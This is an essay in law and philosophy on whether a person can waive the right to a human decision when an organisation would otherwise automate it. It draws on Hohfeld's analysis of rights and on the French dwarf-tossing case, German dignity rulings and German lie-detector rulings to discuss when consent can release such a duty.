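# Whether a person can waive the right to a human decision

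## What the right is, and what it means to waive it

The right to a human decision is a person's right to have a human make, or at least review, an important decision about her that an organisation might otherwise leave to a machine. France passed an early version in 1978, and the European Union has one in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Shany's 2023 survey of such laws, *From digital rights to international human rights*, lists others in China, several American states and an African Union treaty. Lawmakers have defended the right by appealing to dignity, accountability and the danger of arbitrary results. A further question is whether the decision subject, the person the right protects, may give it up.

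A woman applying for a bank loan might have to choose between an instant automated decision and a loan officer's decision, which takes three days and costs more. She may well prefer the automated one. Shany acknowledges in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that some people would rather have AI systems make decisions that affect their lives, and he expects the scope of individual choice to become a key question. If she chooses the automated decision, she may be giving up a right in exchange for speed and a lower fee. Whether she is giving one up, and whether she can, depends on what the right consists of.

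### What counts as a human decision

A human decision is a decision about a person in which a human uses judgment and has the authority to reach a different outcome. A solely automated decision is one that seriously affects a person and in which no human takes a meaningful part. British law uses nearly the same definition. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and restrictions apply if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

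The hard cases involve a human who is present but does very little. Suppose the loan officer sees a low score and a red box marked "decline", and presses the button. California's privacy regulator has a three-part test for this situation, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. An officer who only presses the button fails the second part, whatever her authority. Britain's data protection regulator published draft guidance on human involvement in March 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the people who designed the system do not count as human involvement merely because they built it, since they finished their work before any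 real decision came up. The standard is much lower for the British intelligence services. Under the 2025 Act, their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the result.

Where lawmakers set this bar matters a good deal for waiver. If pressing the button were enough, the bank could meet its duty at almost no cost and would have no reason to ask anyone for a waiver. An applicant who waited three days and paid the higher fee would get only a person pressing the button. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the subject, predicts that decision-makers combining humans and AI will further blur the line between human and machine decisions. Huq thinks the line was never very sharp. On his account, in the 2020 law review article *A Right to a Human Decision*, claims to a human decision are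 mainly about when humans get involved, and much less about whether they do.

### Three forms of the right

The forms of the right also differ in timing. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision with a human reviewer, a right to opt out before the machine decides, and a right to exclude machines altogether from certain kinds of decision. Shany makes almost the same distinction, between a right of appeal, an opt-out and a ban.

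The bank's offer has a different effect under each form of the right. With a right of review, the automated system may decide first, and the applicant can then take a refusal to a person with the final say. She keeps this right if she chooses the instant answer, unless the bank also asks her to accept that answer as final. With an opt-out, she can insist on a loan officer before the system runs. If she chooses the automated decision, she has not opted out, and the right has worked as its drafters intended. A problem arises only if the bank wants her to promise never to opt out in future, or makes opting out expensive. Under exclusion, the bank may not leave loan decisions to a machine, whether or not anybody complains, so the cheap instant option is unlawful unless the applicant can release the bank from its duty.

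Some scholars doubt that the right is justified at all. Huq examined four possible grounds for it and found that none provides a general justification. Adams-Prassl concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right "has failed on all counts". The question of waiver still arises wherever the right exists.

### How a waiver works

Lawyers and philosophers usually describe waivers in terms from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who broke rights down into a few basic elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* sets these out. A person has a claim that someone else do something if and only if the other has a duty to her to do it. She has a privilege to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a power if she can change her own or someone else's claims, duties or other such elements.

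If the law entitles the applicant to a human decision without her having to ask, she has a claim that a human being decide on her loan, and the bank has a duty to her to see that one does. When she chooses the instant answer, she uses a power to end that duty for this application, and the bank gains the privilege of letting the machine decide alone. Similarly, a man who invites his neighbour in for coffee waives his claim that the neighbour stay off his property, and the neighbour is then free to walk in.

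On this analysis, the applicant's waiver releases only this bank, and only from one duty. Any other duties the bank has to her, such as a duty not to discriminate, still stand. Normally she also has what Hohfeld called an immunity: other people lack the power to waive her claim for her. A bank therefore cannot create her waiver just by writing it into its standard terms. She has to do something that counts as exercising her power to waive, and much of the law of consent is about what counts.

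Alternatively, she may have no such power. In that case the bank breaches its duty by leaving the decision to the machine, even if she ticks the box, means it and is pleased with the result. Such a right is non-waivable, which means that the matching duty stays in force whatever the right's holder agrees to.

A duty can also survive her agreement because other people have a claim to its performance. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, uses the example of schooling. One could understand the right to education as each citizen's claim to live in an educated society. A child would then have to go to school because of everyone else's rights, and only they could excuse him. Feinberg doubts that people ordinarily mean this by the phrase. If the bank must keep humans in lending partly for the sake of other borrowers, one borrower's signature cannot release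 it completely. So saying that the applicant "cannot waive" the right may mean that she lacks the power to release the bank from a duty it has to her, or that the bank has the duty to other people as well. These two claims need separate arguments.

### Waiver, alienation, forfeiture and non-use

A person can end up without what a right protects in several ways, and people often confuse them. Feinberg spent much of his lecture distinguishing them, because he wanted to know whether an inalienable right to life is compatible with a right to die. The licence and Chicago examples in the table are his, and the computer example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

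| | What happens | Everyday case | The loan applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | The holder releases someone from a duty for an occasion or a period, and keeps the right | Letting a friend use your computer | She takes the instant decision on this application |
| Alienation | The holder gives up the right itself and cannot claim it again | Giving the computer away | She signs a term under which no human will ever decide any application she makes |
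| Forfeiture | The holder loses the right through her own fault or neglect | A negligent driver loses his licence | She misses the deadline for requesting a review |
| Non-use | The holder leaves the right alone, and other people's duties stay as they were | Never moving to Chicago, though free to go | The machine refuses her, she could ask for a person to look at the case, and she does not bother |

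A customer who has not asked her bank for a review has not told the bank that it need not provide one, and she can still ask for one until any deadline passes. But the bank has an obvious reason to treat her not asking as a waiver.

The border between waiver and alienation is less firm than the table suggests. Feinberg imagines a community with an annual spring rite, in which men of a certain age may choose to go into a forest with knives, clubs and bows and hunt one another for an hour. Each player has released the others from their duty not to kill him, and he cannot regain that protection before the hour is up, even if he changes his mind. Feinberg calls this waiving in a strong sense, and says it is really short-term renunciation. In the weaker and more familiar sense, a person who waives a right can change her mind at any point, as she can with a living will. The most extreme case he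 considers is a contract that gives somebody else a permanent, irrevocable right to kill you. He regards the difference between the rite and the contract as one of degree. A bank applicant's waiver of a human decision can also vary in degree. She might waive it for one application, for every adjustment to a mortgage over twenty-five years, or for all her future dealings with the lender. If she cannot revoke the twenty-five-year waiver, it differs little from alienation in practice.

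Some writers use these words differently. Chwang's *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, a 2008 article on medical ethics, treats waiving and alienating as synonyms, so a right it calls "alienable" may be one that its holder can only waive.

A right can be inalienable and still be waivable. This matters in human rights law because Shany lists inalienability among the features that distinguish human rights from ordinary legal rights, and he thinks the right to a human decision is well on its way to becoming a human right. In the sense that Feinberg attributes to Jefferson and the other American founders, an inalienable right is one that its holder cannot give away, but she can keep such a right while choosing not to insist on it in a particular case. Shany uses the term somewhat differently, for a right that does not depend on a person's status or conduct and is therefore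 irrevocable. This is closer to what Feinberg calls an indefeasible right, one that others cannot take from you without your consent. The applicant's right could be both inalienable and indefeasible, and she might still be free to choose the machine.

She would not be free to do so if the right were what Feinberg calls mandatory, meaning that its holder may exercise it in only one way. His main example, taken from the philosopher Martin Golding, is again schooling, since children have both a right and a duty to attend. Feinberg found this reasonable for children but "offensively demeaning" as a way of treating autonomous adults. A non-waivable right to a human decision would be much milder than compulsory schooling, since nobody has to apply for a loan. Still, an applicant who wanted the quick answer would have to go without it for her own supposed good. A defender of the rule has to justify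 that, unless the reason for the rule is how her choice affects other people.

### Two theories of what rights are for

Whether a right can be non-waivable depends on what one thinks a right does for its holder. Philosophers have argued over this for centuries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main camps.

Will theorists, among them Kant and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, hold that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, which makes her, in Hart's phrase, "a small scale sovereign". The owner of a computer has a right over it because she decides who may touch it. On this view the power to waive is part of what makes something a right, so there can be no right that its holder cannot waive. Critics object that most people believe they have a right not to be enslaved, and few think they could sign it away. Will theorists also have difficulty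 with infants and people in comas, who cannot control anyone's duties but surely have a right not to be tortured.

Interest theorists, such as Bentham and Joseph Raz, say that rights exist to make their holders better off. In Raz's version, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to put somebody else under a duty. On this view, as *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?* states it, the holder's authority to demand or waive the duty is neither necessary nor sufficient for her to have a legal right. The interest theory allows for infants' rights and for rights that nobody can waive, but it too has counterexamples. If your spouse holds a winning lottery ticket, you have a strong interest in the payout but no right that the lottery pay your spouse.

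The choice between these theories does not by itself settle whether the law should let the loan applicant give up a human decision. A will theorist can support a law that makes the bank use a human whatever the applicant says, but will deny that the law gives her a right and will class it with other regulations that bind banks. An interest theorist is committed only to the possibility of non-waivable rights, and still has to show that the applicant is better off without the power to waive this one. That depends partly on how often people in her position choose badly or under pressure.

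Gopal Sreenivasan's hybrid theory, which the Encyclopedia also reports, is more useful here. Sreenivasan proposes that a claim-right gives its holder as much control over another's duty as advances her interests. That control could be total, partial or absent. It could also differ between parts of a right, and the right to a human decision has more than one part.

### Three things the applicant might give up

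When the bank asks the applicant to accept a decision made by a machine, it could be asking her to give up having a human make the first decision, having a human review it later, or being able to reclaim her right to a human decision.

The first decision is the initial yes or no on her loan. If she waives only the right to have a human make that decision, a machine judges her application, but a person will reconsider it if she objects. Somebody who values human decisions mainly as a protection against mistakes could easily accept this waiver. It would be unacceptable to anyone who thinks it degrading for a machine to judge a person, because on that view the wrong has already happened before a reviewer sees the case.

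The later review is a human's reconsideration of what the machine decided. Without it, an applicant whom the system has confused with someone of the same name has nobody at the bank to tell. The risk of mistakes is therefore a reason not to waive the review, even for someone who was relaxed about the first decision. Current British law draws roughly this distinction between the first decision and the review. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the rules that took effect in February 2026 as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". For most personal data, a lender no longer needs a special exception before it lets a machine decide, but under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* it must enable the customer to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. The section that imposes this duty contains no exception for a customer who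 has agreed to do without these safeguards.

The power to reclaim is the ability to withdraw a waiver and ask for a human after all. Its importance depends on when it can be used. If the applicant changes her mind an hour before the system runs, the bank loses very little. If she can change it after seeing a refusal, she gets a discounted decision from the system and then a second decision from a human. The power then amounts to a right of review, and the bank will probably stop offering the discount. The power matters most in a long relationship. Suppose the bank's system resets her credit limit every month. If she kept the power to reclaim, she could accept the system's limits until it gave her a bad one, then have a loan officer set the limit from the following month.

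Medical research provides a precedent for treating the power to withdraw consent separately from the protection being waived. A volunteer may agree to let researchers do things to her body that would otherwise be an assault, so she can waive the underlying protection. But the main codes do not let her give up the ability to stop. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, gives her the right to withdraw her consent "at any time without reprisal", and American federal regulations contain a similar rule.

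Chwang thinks this consensus is morally mistaken, though he leaves open what the law should be. He describes a study of a safe but very expensive drug, in which each volunteer must keep a clip on her finger for five minutes. The researcher cannot afford to lose a single reading, so the study will not happen without a guarantee that nobody will withdraw, and volunteers who would have benefited from taking part will lose that benefit. As far as Chwang can find, forbidding them to waive the right to withdraw for five minutes protects none of their interests. It also overrides what he calls a second-order right, the right to decide whether to give up a first-order right. He thinks the irreversibility of this choice is a reason to make quite sure the volunteer means it, as surgeons do before an amputation, but not a reason to prohibit it. He would also permit what he calls conditioning, in which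 a person keeps the right but agrees to pay a penalty if she exercises it. A bank would be conditioning the right to a human decision if it charged customers a fee to return to a human.

His argument applies only partly to the loan. It works well for a single application, where the applicant binds herself briefly and knows more or less what she is getting. It is weaker for the monthly credit limit, because she would be binding herself for years to a system that the bank may change. Chwang similarly concedes that the right to withdraw from a research study might be as inalienable as the right against slavery if the study lasted for its subjects' whole lives and severely restricted how they could live.

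## The dwarf-tossing case and dignity that consent cannot remove

Courts have sometimes held that a person cannot release others from their duty to respect his dignity, even if he understands the arrangement, wants it and profits from it. The usual example is Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who made his living by letting nightclub customers throw him. His case did not involve automated decisions, but anyone who thinks that dignity prevents people from waiving the right to a human decision must justify overriding their consent, as French and German judges have had to do in other contexts.

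### The ban at Morsang-sur-Orge

Wackenheim was 24 when he joined the shows in July 1991. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), he wore protective gear, and customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed. His employer, Fun Production, toured the act around discotheques. Patrick Frydman's opinion to the court that finally decided the case, *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995), describes more or less drunken customers picking up the performer by a handle, like a suitcase. The press reported a French record of 3.30 metres. Wackenheim told journalists that he had been lonely and out of work before he took the job, and that he now belonged to a troupe and earned 20,000 francs a month.

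On 25 October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a dwarf-tossing show planned for that day at the Embassy Club. A month later the interior minister urged prefects to have such shows banned everywhere, and in January 1992 the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned one too. Wackenheim and his employer challenged both mayors' bans and won both cases. In February 1992 the administrative court in Versailles found no evidence that the Morsang show would have disturbed order, peace or health in the town. It held that even if the show was degrading, a mayor could not ban it unless local circumstances called for a ban. In October the court in Marseille annulled the Aix ban because it saw no affront to human dignity. Each court awarded 10,000 francs in compensation.

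Both towns appealed, and on 27 October 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed both judgments. The towns had a weak case on traditional grounds, because French mayors have police powers to keep order and nobody had planned even a demonstration against the show. Frydman conceded that a few indignant letters did not justify a ban. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the judges resolved this problem by declaring respect for human dignity to be one of the elements of public order. A show that violates dignity then disturbs public order by definition, so the mayor need not expect violence or show that his town has special circumstances. A French textbook, *L'essentiel du droit administratif général*, explains that the idea of dignity does not allow for different assessments in different communes.

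The judges held that the show undermined human dignity "by its very object", because spectators used a person with a physical disability as a projectile and the organisers presented him as disabled. The mayor could ban it even though the organisers had taken safety precautions and Wackenheim took part freely and for pay. Freedom of work and of trade did not prevent a ban if nothing less would end the disturbance, and the judges thought nothing less would. The essay *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* points out that they did not order any mayor to ban such shows, but Frydman thought that every mayor who followed their reasoning would have to.

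### Why his consent did not count

The court said in its judgment that Wackenheim's consent made no difference, but it did not explain why. One has to turn to Frydman, the court's government commissioner, for reasons. Despite the title, the commissioner was an independent member of the court who advised it on the law.

Frydman argued that dignity is an absolute concept and cannot depend on what each person thinks of it. He compared the case with criminal law, where a victim's consent does not make violence lawful, and with seat belt and motorcycle helmet rules, which show that the authorities may protect people from themselves. He thought the pay made things worse, because dignity must stay outside commerce. He also said that if Wackenheim's consent decided the matter, one man's advantage would count for more than preventing the humiliation of a whole community. The national association of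 people of short stature had protested publicly, as had the actress Mimie Mathy, who has dwarfism.

The comparison with seat belts is weak. A seat belt protects the driver from something he would also consider an injury, whereas Frydman set aside the claim that the throwing was dangerous. That left only the degradation, which Wackenheim denied. The comparison with violence is also weak, because the law lets people consent to some blows. In 1924 the Conseil d'État had upheld a mayor's ban on a boxing match on the grounds that the match was brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene", but Frydman admitted that this judgment had aged.

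The argument about the community is better because it does not require the court to know more about Wackenheim's dignity than he does. If other people with dwarfism have a claim against anyone staging such shows, he cannot waive it for them, just as Feinberg's schoolchild could not excuse himself from school. The weakness of this argument is that someone must decide who speaks for the group. According to the essay on Wackenheim's agency, people with dwarfism disagree about politics and liberty like everyone else, and part of their dignity is that they cannot be reduced to their membership of a group.

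Wackenheim told the UN committee that there was no work for dwarves in France and that his job did not offend human dignity "since dignity consists in having a job". He had also pointed out that the minister whose circular had cost him his job would have trouble finding him another, since the police, which the minister ran, had a minimum height. Frydman called this argument morally embarrassing but did not think it affected the law. It is stronger than he allowed, because Wackenheim was saying that the ban had damaged the dignity it was supposed to protect, not asking the court to put money above dignity. After 1995 Fun Production gave up the shows, and he was out of work again.

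The ruling still has authority in France. In January 2014 the Conseil d'État relied partly on dignity to stop a show by the comedian Dieudonné. The textbook describes that order as controversial. *L'ordre public*, a speech on the court's website, treats respect for dignity as part of an "immaterial" public order and gives defending the Holocaust as an example of a violation. The victims of such speech have not agreed to it, so these later applications do not test the 1995 ruling's position on consent, which is the part relevant to waiver. Morsang-sur-Orge (2025) marked the ruling's thirtieth anniversary with several days of talks on respect for human dignity.

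### What the UN committee decided

Wackenheim also complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which took up the complaint in February 1994, while the French appeals were still pending. The Commission declared it inadmissible in October 1996, partly because he had not first used all the remedies available in France. A month later he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee adopted its views on 15 July 2002. Its decision was much narrower than a finding that nobody can waive his dignity, although UN News, in *UN panel adopts findings on individual complaints of human rights violations*, reported that the Committee had "upheld the ban".

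The Committee dismissed most of the complaint without considering whether it was justified. Wackenheim had given no grounds for his claims that France had violated his liberty and his right to recognition as a person before the law. His claim about private life was inadmissible because he had never raised it in the French courts. This claim probably mattered most for waiver, since the Committee could have used it to consider how far a man may decide for himself what his dignity permits. The Committee therefore did not rule on France's arguments that being thrown in public for a living is not part of private life and that, even if it were, respect for dignity would justify the restriction.

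The Committee considered only the discrimination complaint on its merits. The ban applied only to people with dwarfism, so the Committee asked whether this difference in treatment had objective and reasonable grounds. It found such grounds because people with dwarfism were "the only persons capable of being thrown". It also accepted that the ban was not abusive and was necessary to protect public order, which "brings into play considerations of human dignity" compatible with the Covenant. The Committee acknowledged that other activities might deserve a ban on similar grounds, but held that this did not make the ban discriminatory. It concluded that France had not violated Article 26, the Covenant's guarantee of equality before the law.

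A state may therefore count dignity as part of public order without discriminating against the people it stops from performing. The Committee did not say that states must do so, and nothing in its decision suggests that a country would have breached the Covenant by letting Wackenheim go on working. The Committee also never mentions his consent in its reasoning on the merits.

### The peep-show and the brothel bar

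German courts had reached a similar position earlier, by different reasoning. The German constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable and obliging the state to protect it. In 1981 the Federal Administrative Court refused a businessman a licence for a peep-show. Customers sat in closed individual booths and put in coins to watch a naked woman (Harrer and Valentiner, 2024, *Würde, Freiheit, Gleichheit*).

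Völzmann's book on discriminatory advertising, *Geschlechtsdiskriminierende Wirtschaftswerbung* (2014), quotes the central passages. The judges distinguished the peep-show from striptease. In a peep-show, they said, the organiser degrades the woman by offering her like an object to stimulate the customers. Her consent did not remove the violation, they reasoned, because dignity is an objective value that the individual cannot effectively renounce. Its importance reaches beyond the individual, so the state must defend it even when her own idea of it differs.

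The administrative court in Neustadt applied this reasoning to dwarf throwing, in a decision reported in 1993. It said the show's appeal lay in the chance to demonstrate one's physical superiority, to applause, over someone who put up with it for money, and not in the skill of the man being thrown. The judges feared that such shows would lower people's inhibitions in dealing with others. They also held that throwing any human being like a piece of sports equipment was immoral, whether he had dwarfism or was just particularly light, and that the man's dwarfism and the word "dwarf" in the advertising made it worse. The court's reference to a particularly light person is hard to reconcile with the UN committee's later statement that only people with dwarfism can be thrown.

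According to Völzmann, most German legal scholars reject the idea that a person who acts freely can violate her own dignity. They see self-determination as the core of dignity, so they regard each person as the authority on what her own dignity requires. They object that the peep-show judges turned a guarantee that binds the state and protects the citizen into a duty that binds the citizen. Some add that the woman in the peep-show was exercising her dignity, not renouncing it, when she decided what to do. A minority defends a core of dignity beyond the individual's control, but several of these scholars would let the state enforce it only in rare and extreme cases.

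Part of the disagreement comes from the German word *unverfügbar*, "not at anyone's disposal", which the peep-show judges applied to dignity. *Menschenwürde* (von der Pfordten and Gisbertz-Astolfi, 2022) explains the word to mean that dignity is not at the disposal of other individuals, society or the state, who can neither grant it nor take it away. It does not follow that a person may not decide for herself how to live with it. Feinberg's distinction between a right that others cannot take from you and a right that you must exercise in one particular way applies here too. The peep-show judges moved from the first to the second without much argument.

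In 2000 the administrative court in Berlin sided with the critics. The case note *Sittenwidrigkeit der nackten Bürgerin* describes how the owner of a bar called Café Pssst rented rooms at the back to prostitutes, who were free to decide whether, when and how they worked. The authorities would have tolerated this if she had put a front man in charge of the brothel. She refused, and they revoked her licence for promoting immorality. To find out what German society thought, the court questioned fifty academics, associations, trade unions and church bodies, of which seventeen gave substantive answers. It then ruled in the owner's favour. The judges wrote that anyone who insists on protecting prostitutes' dignity against their will attacks the freedom of self-determination that dignity protects, and entrenches the prostitutes' legal and social disadvantage.

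The Berlin judges had a second reason that would have been enough by itself. Public order law lets the state intervene only when conduct is outwardly visible and can harm the common good. A detective testified that nothing unusual happened in the bar, and what adults lawfully did in the back room disturbed nobody.

The Federal Constitutional Court has since given the critics' view much more weight. Its 2020 judgment on assisted suicide, which Harrer and Valentiner quote, held that dignity is the basis of a person's self-determination, not its limit. The older doctrine survives, though. Völzmann notes that the Federal Administrative Court has continued to treat consent as irrelevant when superiors degrade soldiers. That is easier to defend than the peep-show ruling, because a soldier who agrees to something his sergeant proposes may have had little choice.

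### Empowerment, constraint and rank

The bioethicists Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword gave these two ideas of dignity their usual names in a 2001 book. Hennette-Vauchez (2007) quotes their definitions in *When Ambivalent Principles Prevail*. Dignity as empowerment bases human rights on the intrinsic dignity of human beings, and so requires others to respect individual autonomy. Dignity as constraint is "more concerned with human duties than with human rights". On the first view, respecting Wackenheim's dignity meant respecting his decision to take the job. On the second, dignity limited what others could do to him and what he could do himself, even with his consent.

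Dignity as empowerment does not make every agreement valid. Harrer and Valentiner, who hold a version of this view, say that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, the personal capacity to choose between them, and relative freedom from coercion and manipulation. Wackenheim's statement that no other work was available to him therefore casts some doubt on how free his choice was. But it suggests the ban harmed him more, because the mayor took away an option and gave him nothing in its place. Harrer and Valentiner also warn against setting the standard of autonomy too high, since the law would then refuse to recognise the choices of people who are already badly off.

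Supporters of dignity as constraint disagree about what it forbids. Frydman assured the Conseil d'État that the concept was fairly narrow, and that erotic and even pornographic shows would probably not violate dignity, however indelicate they were. Fourteen years earlier, Germany's highest administrative judges had used the same concept against a peep-show. Frydman also remarked that a century before, erotic shows had certainly shocked people more than the exhibition of fairground "freaks" had, and that this order had since reversed. If what dignity forbids depends so much on the period and the country, courts should be cautious about enforcing it against the person it is meant to protect.

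Hennette-Vauchez objects more radically, because she thinks that judges who use dignity in this way are reviving a much older concept, the *dignitas* that went with public office. A holder of *dignitas* had special duties because of his position, and the concept's opposite was equality more than indignity. In her 2011 article *A Human Dignitas*, she finds three similarities between this concept and the dignity of the dwarf-throwing cases. Both are grounds for obligations rather than rights, the obligations are owed to oneself, and the holder cannot give the status up. A judge, for example, cannot excuse people from respecting his office, because that respect is not his to waive. On this reading, the Conseil d'État treated being human as an office that Wackenheim held and could not be allowed to disgrace.

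Waldron (2009), in his Tanner Lectures, agrees that the modern idea of dignity keeps something of its old link with rank, but in his view it now expresses "the high and equal rank of every human person". This answers the charge that dignity is an aristocratic leftover. It leaves the question of waiver open, since high rank used to bring privileges as well as duties, and a nobleman could leave a privilege unused.

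Lawyers often defend dignity by recalling that it became the foundation of human rights after the Second World War. If the duty not to let oneself be thrown has a different origin, as Hennette-Vauchez argues, that postwar history cannot justify it. The duty needs its own defence, as would a duty not to let oneself be judged by a machine. Hennette-Vauchez's history does not prove that the Conseil d'État decided wrongly, because an idea's origins cannot show that it is mistaken.

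### The thrown man and the loan applicant

A legislator impressed by the French ruling might want to forbid banks to offer the instant automated decision, even to customers who ask for it. The way the bans worked gives some support for this. In each case the state acted against a business. The mayors stopped Fun Production from staging a show, and the German authorities refused or revoked the licence of whoever ran the premises. Nobody fined Wackenheim, and the Conseil d'État ordered only the company to pay the towns' costs, as Frydman had suggested in view of Wackenheim's circumstances. A non-waivable right to a human decision would similarly bind the bank without penalising the applicant. She would also lose far less than Wackenheim, who lost his occupation. She would wait three days and pay a higher fee, but she would still get an answer about her loan.

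This makes the restriction easier to bear, but it does not supply a reason for it. The reasons in the French case largely concerned the audience. The mayor was exercising a power over public events, and Frydman objected strongly to the cruelty of having the spectators themselves do the throwing. The applicant has no audience. A computer at the bank compares her file with some thresholds, and the only people who learn the result are those who would have learned it anyway. Frydman quoted a definition by the European Commission of Human Rights on which treatment is degrading if it lowers a person's rank, position or reputation in the eyes of others or in his own. An applicant who prefers the machine, and whose friends never hear about it, does not seem to be lowered in her own eyes or in theirs.

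The peep-show is a closer comparison to automated lending, since its customers sat alone in closed booths and each dealt with the woman in a small commercial transaction. The Neustadt judges argued that licensing a business makes the state partly responsible for what it does to people, and banks need licences too, but the judges were talking about public events. The Berlin judges would have asked what outsiders could see of the bank's conduct, and scoring applications on a server is even less visible than the back room of Café Pssst.

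The argument about the group hardly applies to the applicant. Wackenheim's act could demean other people with dwarfism because the organisers put his dwarfism on display and invited the public to enjoy it. The applicant does not represent anybody, and her choice implies nothing about other borrowers. A defender of the ban could reply that she lowers the standing of human beings in general by letting a machine judge her. But Frydman's argument was strong because it concerned a minority that had long been treated with contempt and had protested against the show. If the group is all of humanity, including the many people who would gladly take the faster answer, it is hard to say who has been humiliated. Her choice may well affect other borrowers in other ways, for instance if human decisions become rarer and more expensive as more people do without them, which would be a reason to limit waivers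 but not one based on degradation.

The idea that nobody may treat a person as an object could carry over to automated decisions. All the rulings against the shows relied on it, and critics of automated decisions often make the similar complaint that the machine reduces a person to her data. The French judges pointed to spectators using a man as a projectile and to the display of his disability, the Neustadt judges to the applause, and the peep-show judges to an organiser who offered a woman as a sexual stimulus. None of the courts found that Wackenheim or the woman in the peep-show had become an object merely because somebody ignored their individuality. The bank's system has no counterpart to the facts the judges cited. A loan officer who applies a fixed formula ignores just as much about the applicant as the system does, and few people would call that an assault on her dignity. So the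 dwarf-tossing case does not support the claim that a machine's judgment is degrading in itself. The German rulings on lie detectors, where a person agrees to assessment by a machine, are a better place to look for an argument that does.

Even a legislator who had such an argument would have to meet one more requirement from the 1995 ruling. The Conseil d'État allowed the ban to override freedom of work and trade only because nothing milder would have ended the disturbance, since there was no respectful way to throw a man. A bank has milder options than abolishing the instant decision, such as telling the applicant plainly what she is choosing and having a loan officer reconsider any refusal. Those measures would be insufficient only if letting a machine decide first were wrong in itself.

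## The German lie-detector rulings on consent to assessment by a machine

Between 1954 and 1998, German judges argued over whether an accused person may agree to let a polygraph, or lie detector, assess his truthfulness. At first they held that the test wronged him even if he wanted it. That position comes closer than anything in the dwarf-tossing case to the claim that assessment by a machine is degrading in itself. The criminal judges eventually dropped this objection where the accused consents, but they still excluded the test because they did not believe it worked.

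### What a polygraph measures, and who wants one

A polygraph records bodily processes that a person cannot directly control, such as blood pressure, pulse, breathing and skin conductivity. No pattern of reactions is unique to lying (Vieten 2023, *Die (Un)zulässigkeit des Lügendetektors*), so an examiner has to interpret the recorded curves.

Examiners use two main methods. In the control question test, the examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to uncomfortable questions about the person's past. BGH (1998), the last of the three main rulings, gives as examples "Did you steal the watch?" and a question about whether the person took anything valuable while at school. In theory, a thief reacts more strongly to the first question and an innocent person to the second. In the guilty knowledge test, the examiner offers several answers to a question, such as where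 the stolen watch was lying, and looks for a stronger reaction to the correct one, which only the culprit should recognise.

A defendant may want a polygraph test because he has no other evidence to offer. Matz (1999), in *Die Anerkennung des Lügendetektors in europäischen Rechtsordnungen*, describes child abuse trials in which the only evidence is the child's word against the defendant's. A psychologist usually gives an opinion on the child's credibility, but the defendant has no comparable expert opinion on his own. All the European legal systems that Matz compares forbid forcing him to take the test, since he need not help to convict himself. The dispute is only about defendants who agree to the test or ask for it.

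### The refusals of 1954 and 1981

In the 1954 case, the prosecution proposed a polygraph test and the defendant agreed. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, held that his consent made no difference. In a passage quoted in Putzke's *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel*, the judges wrote that the unconscious "answers" alongside the conscious reply, and that the accused cannot prevent this. They reasoned that he therefore loses the freedom to decide whether and how to reply, that the examiner gains an "insight into the soul", and that a participant in the trial becomes its object. They relied on the constitutional guarantee of dignity and on section 136a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which bans certain methods of questioning, such as hypnosis, even with consent. They added that their ruling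 did not depend on whether the polygraph worked. Matz suggests that fresh memories of Nazi interrogations may have made the judges especially sensitive.

The same judges allowed courts to consider unconscious reactions that people can observe without an instrument. Defendants cannot control blushing either, so lack of control cannot have been the judges' whole objection. They were troubled that the lie detector exposed something otherwise hidden. Gerhold, in *Der Einsatz von Lügendetektorsoftware im Strafprozess*, concludes that this objection does not apply to newer lie-detection software, which uses a camera and microphone to analyse expressions and speech that a judge could also observe. The objection applies even less to a bank's system that reads an applicant's income and debts from her file.

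According to *The Legal Status of the Polygraph in Germany* (Floren, 2025), a screening committee of the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1981 on the case of a man whom a court had sentenced to life imprisonment for murder after refusing him a polygraph test. The committee upheld the refusal. It said that the test devalues a person's statement as his own achievement and makes him "a mere appendage of an apparatus". This objection is more general than the one from 1954, because it concerns the person's relation to the machine as well as the exposure of his inner life.

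The committee based its decision on the right of personality, which German courts derive partly from dignity, and not on dignity alone. The state can sometimes justify interfering with that right, and a person can sometimes consent to interference, so the committee had to explain why neither applied. It said that even a test with 90 per cent accuracy would yield only an indication of innocence, too little to justify such a serious intrusion. It also said that a man facing a heavy sentence cannot turn down a test that offers him a chance, so his consent is not voluntary.

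Gerhold summarises the sharp criticism of both answers. The legal scholar Jürgen Schwabe pointed out that the committee had preferred the risk of an innocent man spending his life in prison to a short test. Knut Amelung argued that a person under lawful pressure from the state must be free to sacrifice something he values less to save something he values more. German law often accepts such choices. A convict may agree to addiction treatment to get a suspended sentence, and the statute on voluntary castration says a man's consent is not invalid merely because he is in custody. Gerhold adds that a cancer patient can consent to an operation even though the alternative is death.

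These examples show that having only one good option does not make consent involuntary. If the committee was worried about the defendant's lack of alternatives, it did not help him by taking away the option he wanted, just as taking away Wackenheim's had not helped Wackenheim.

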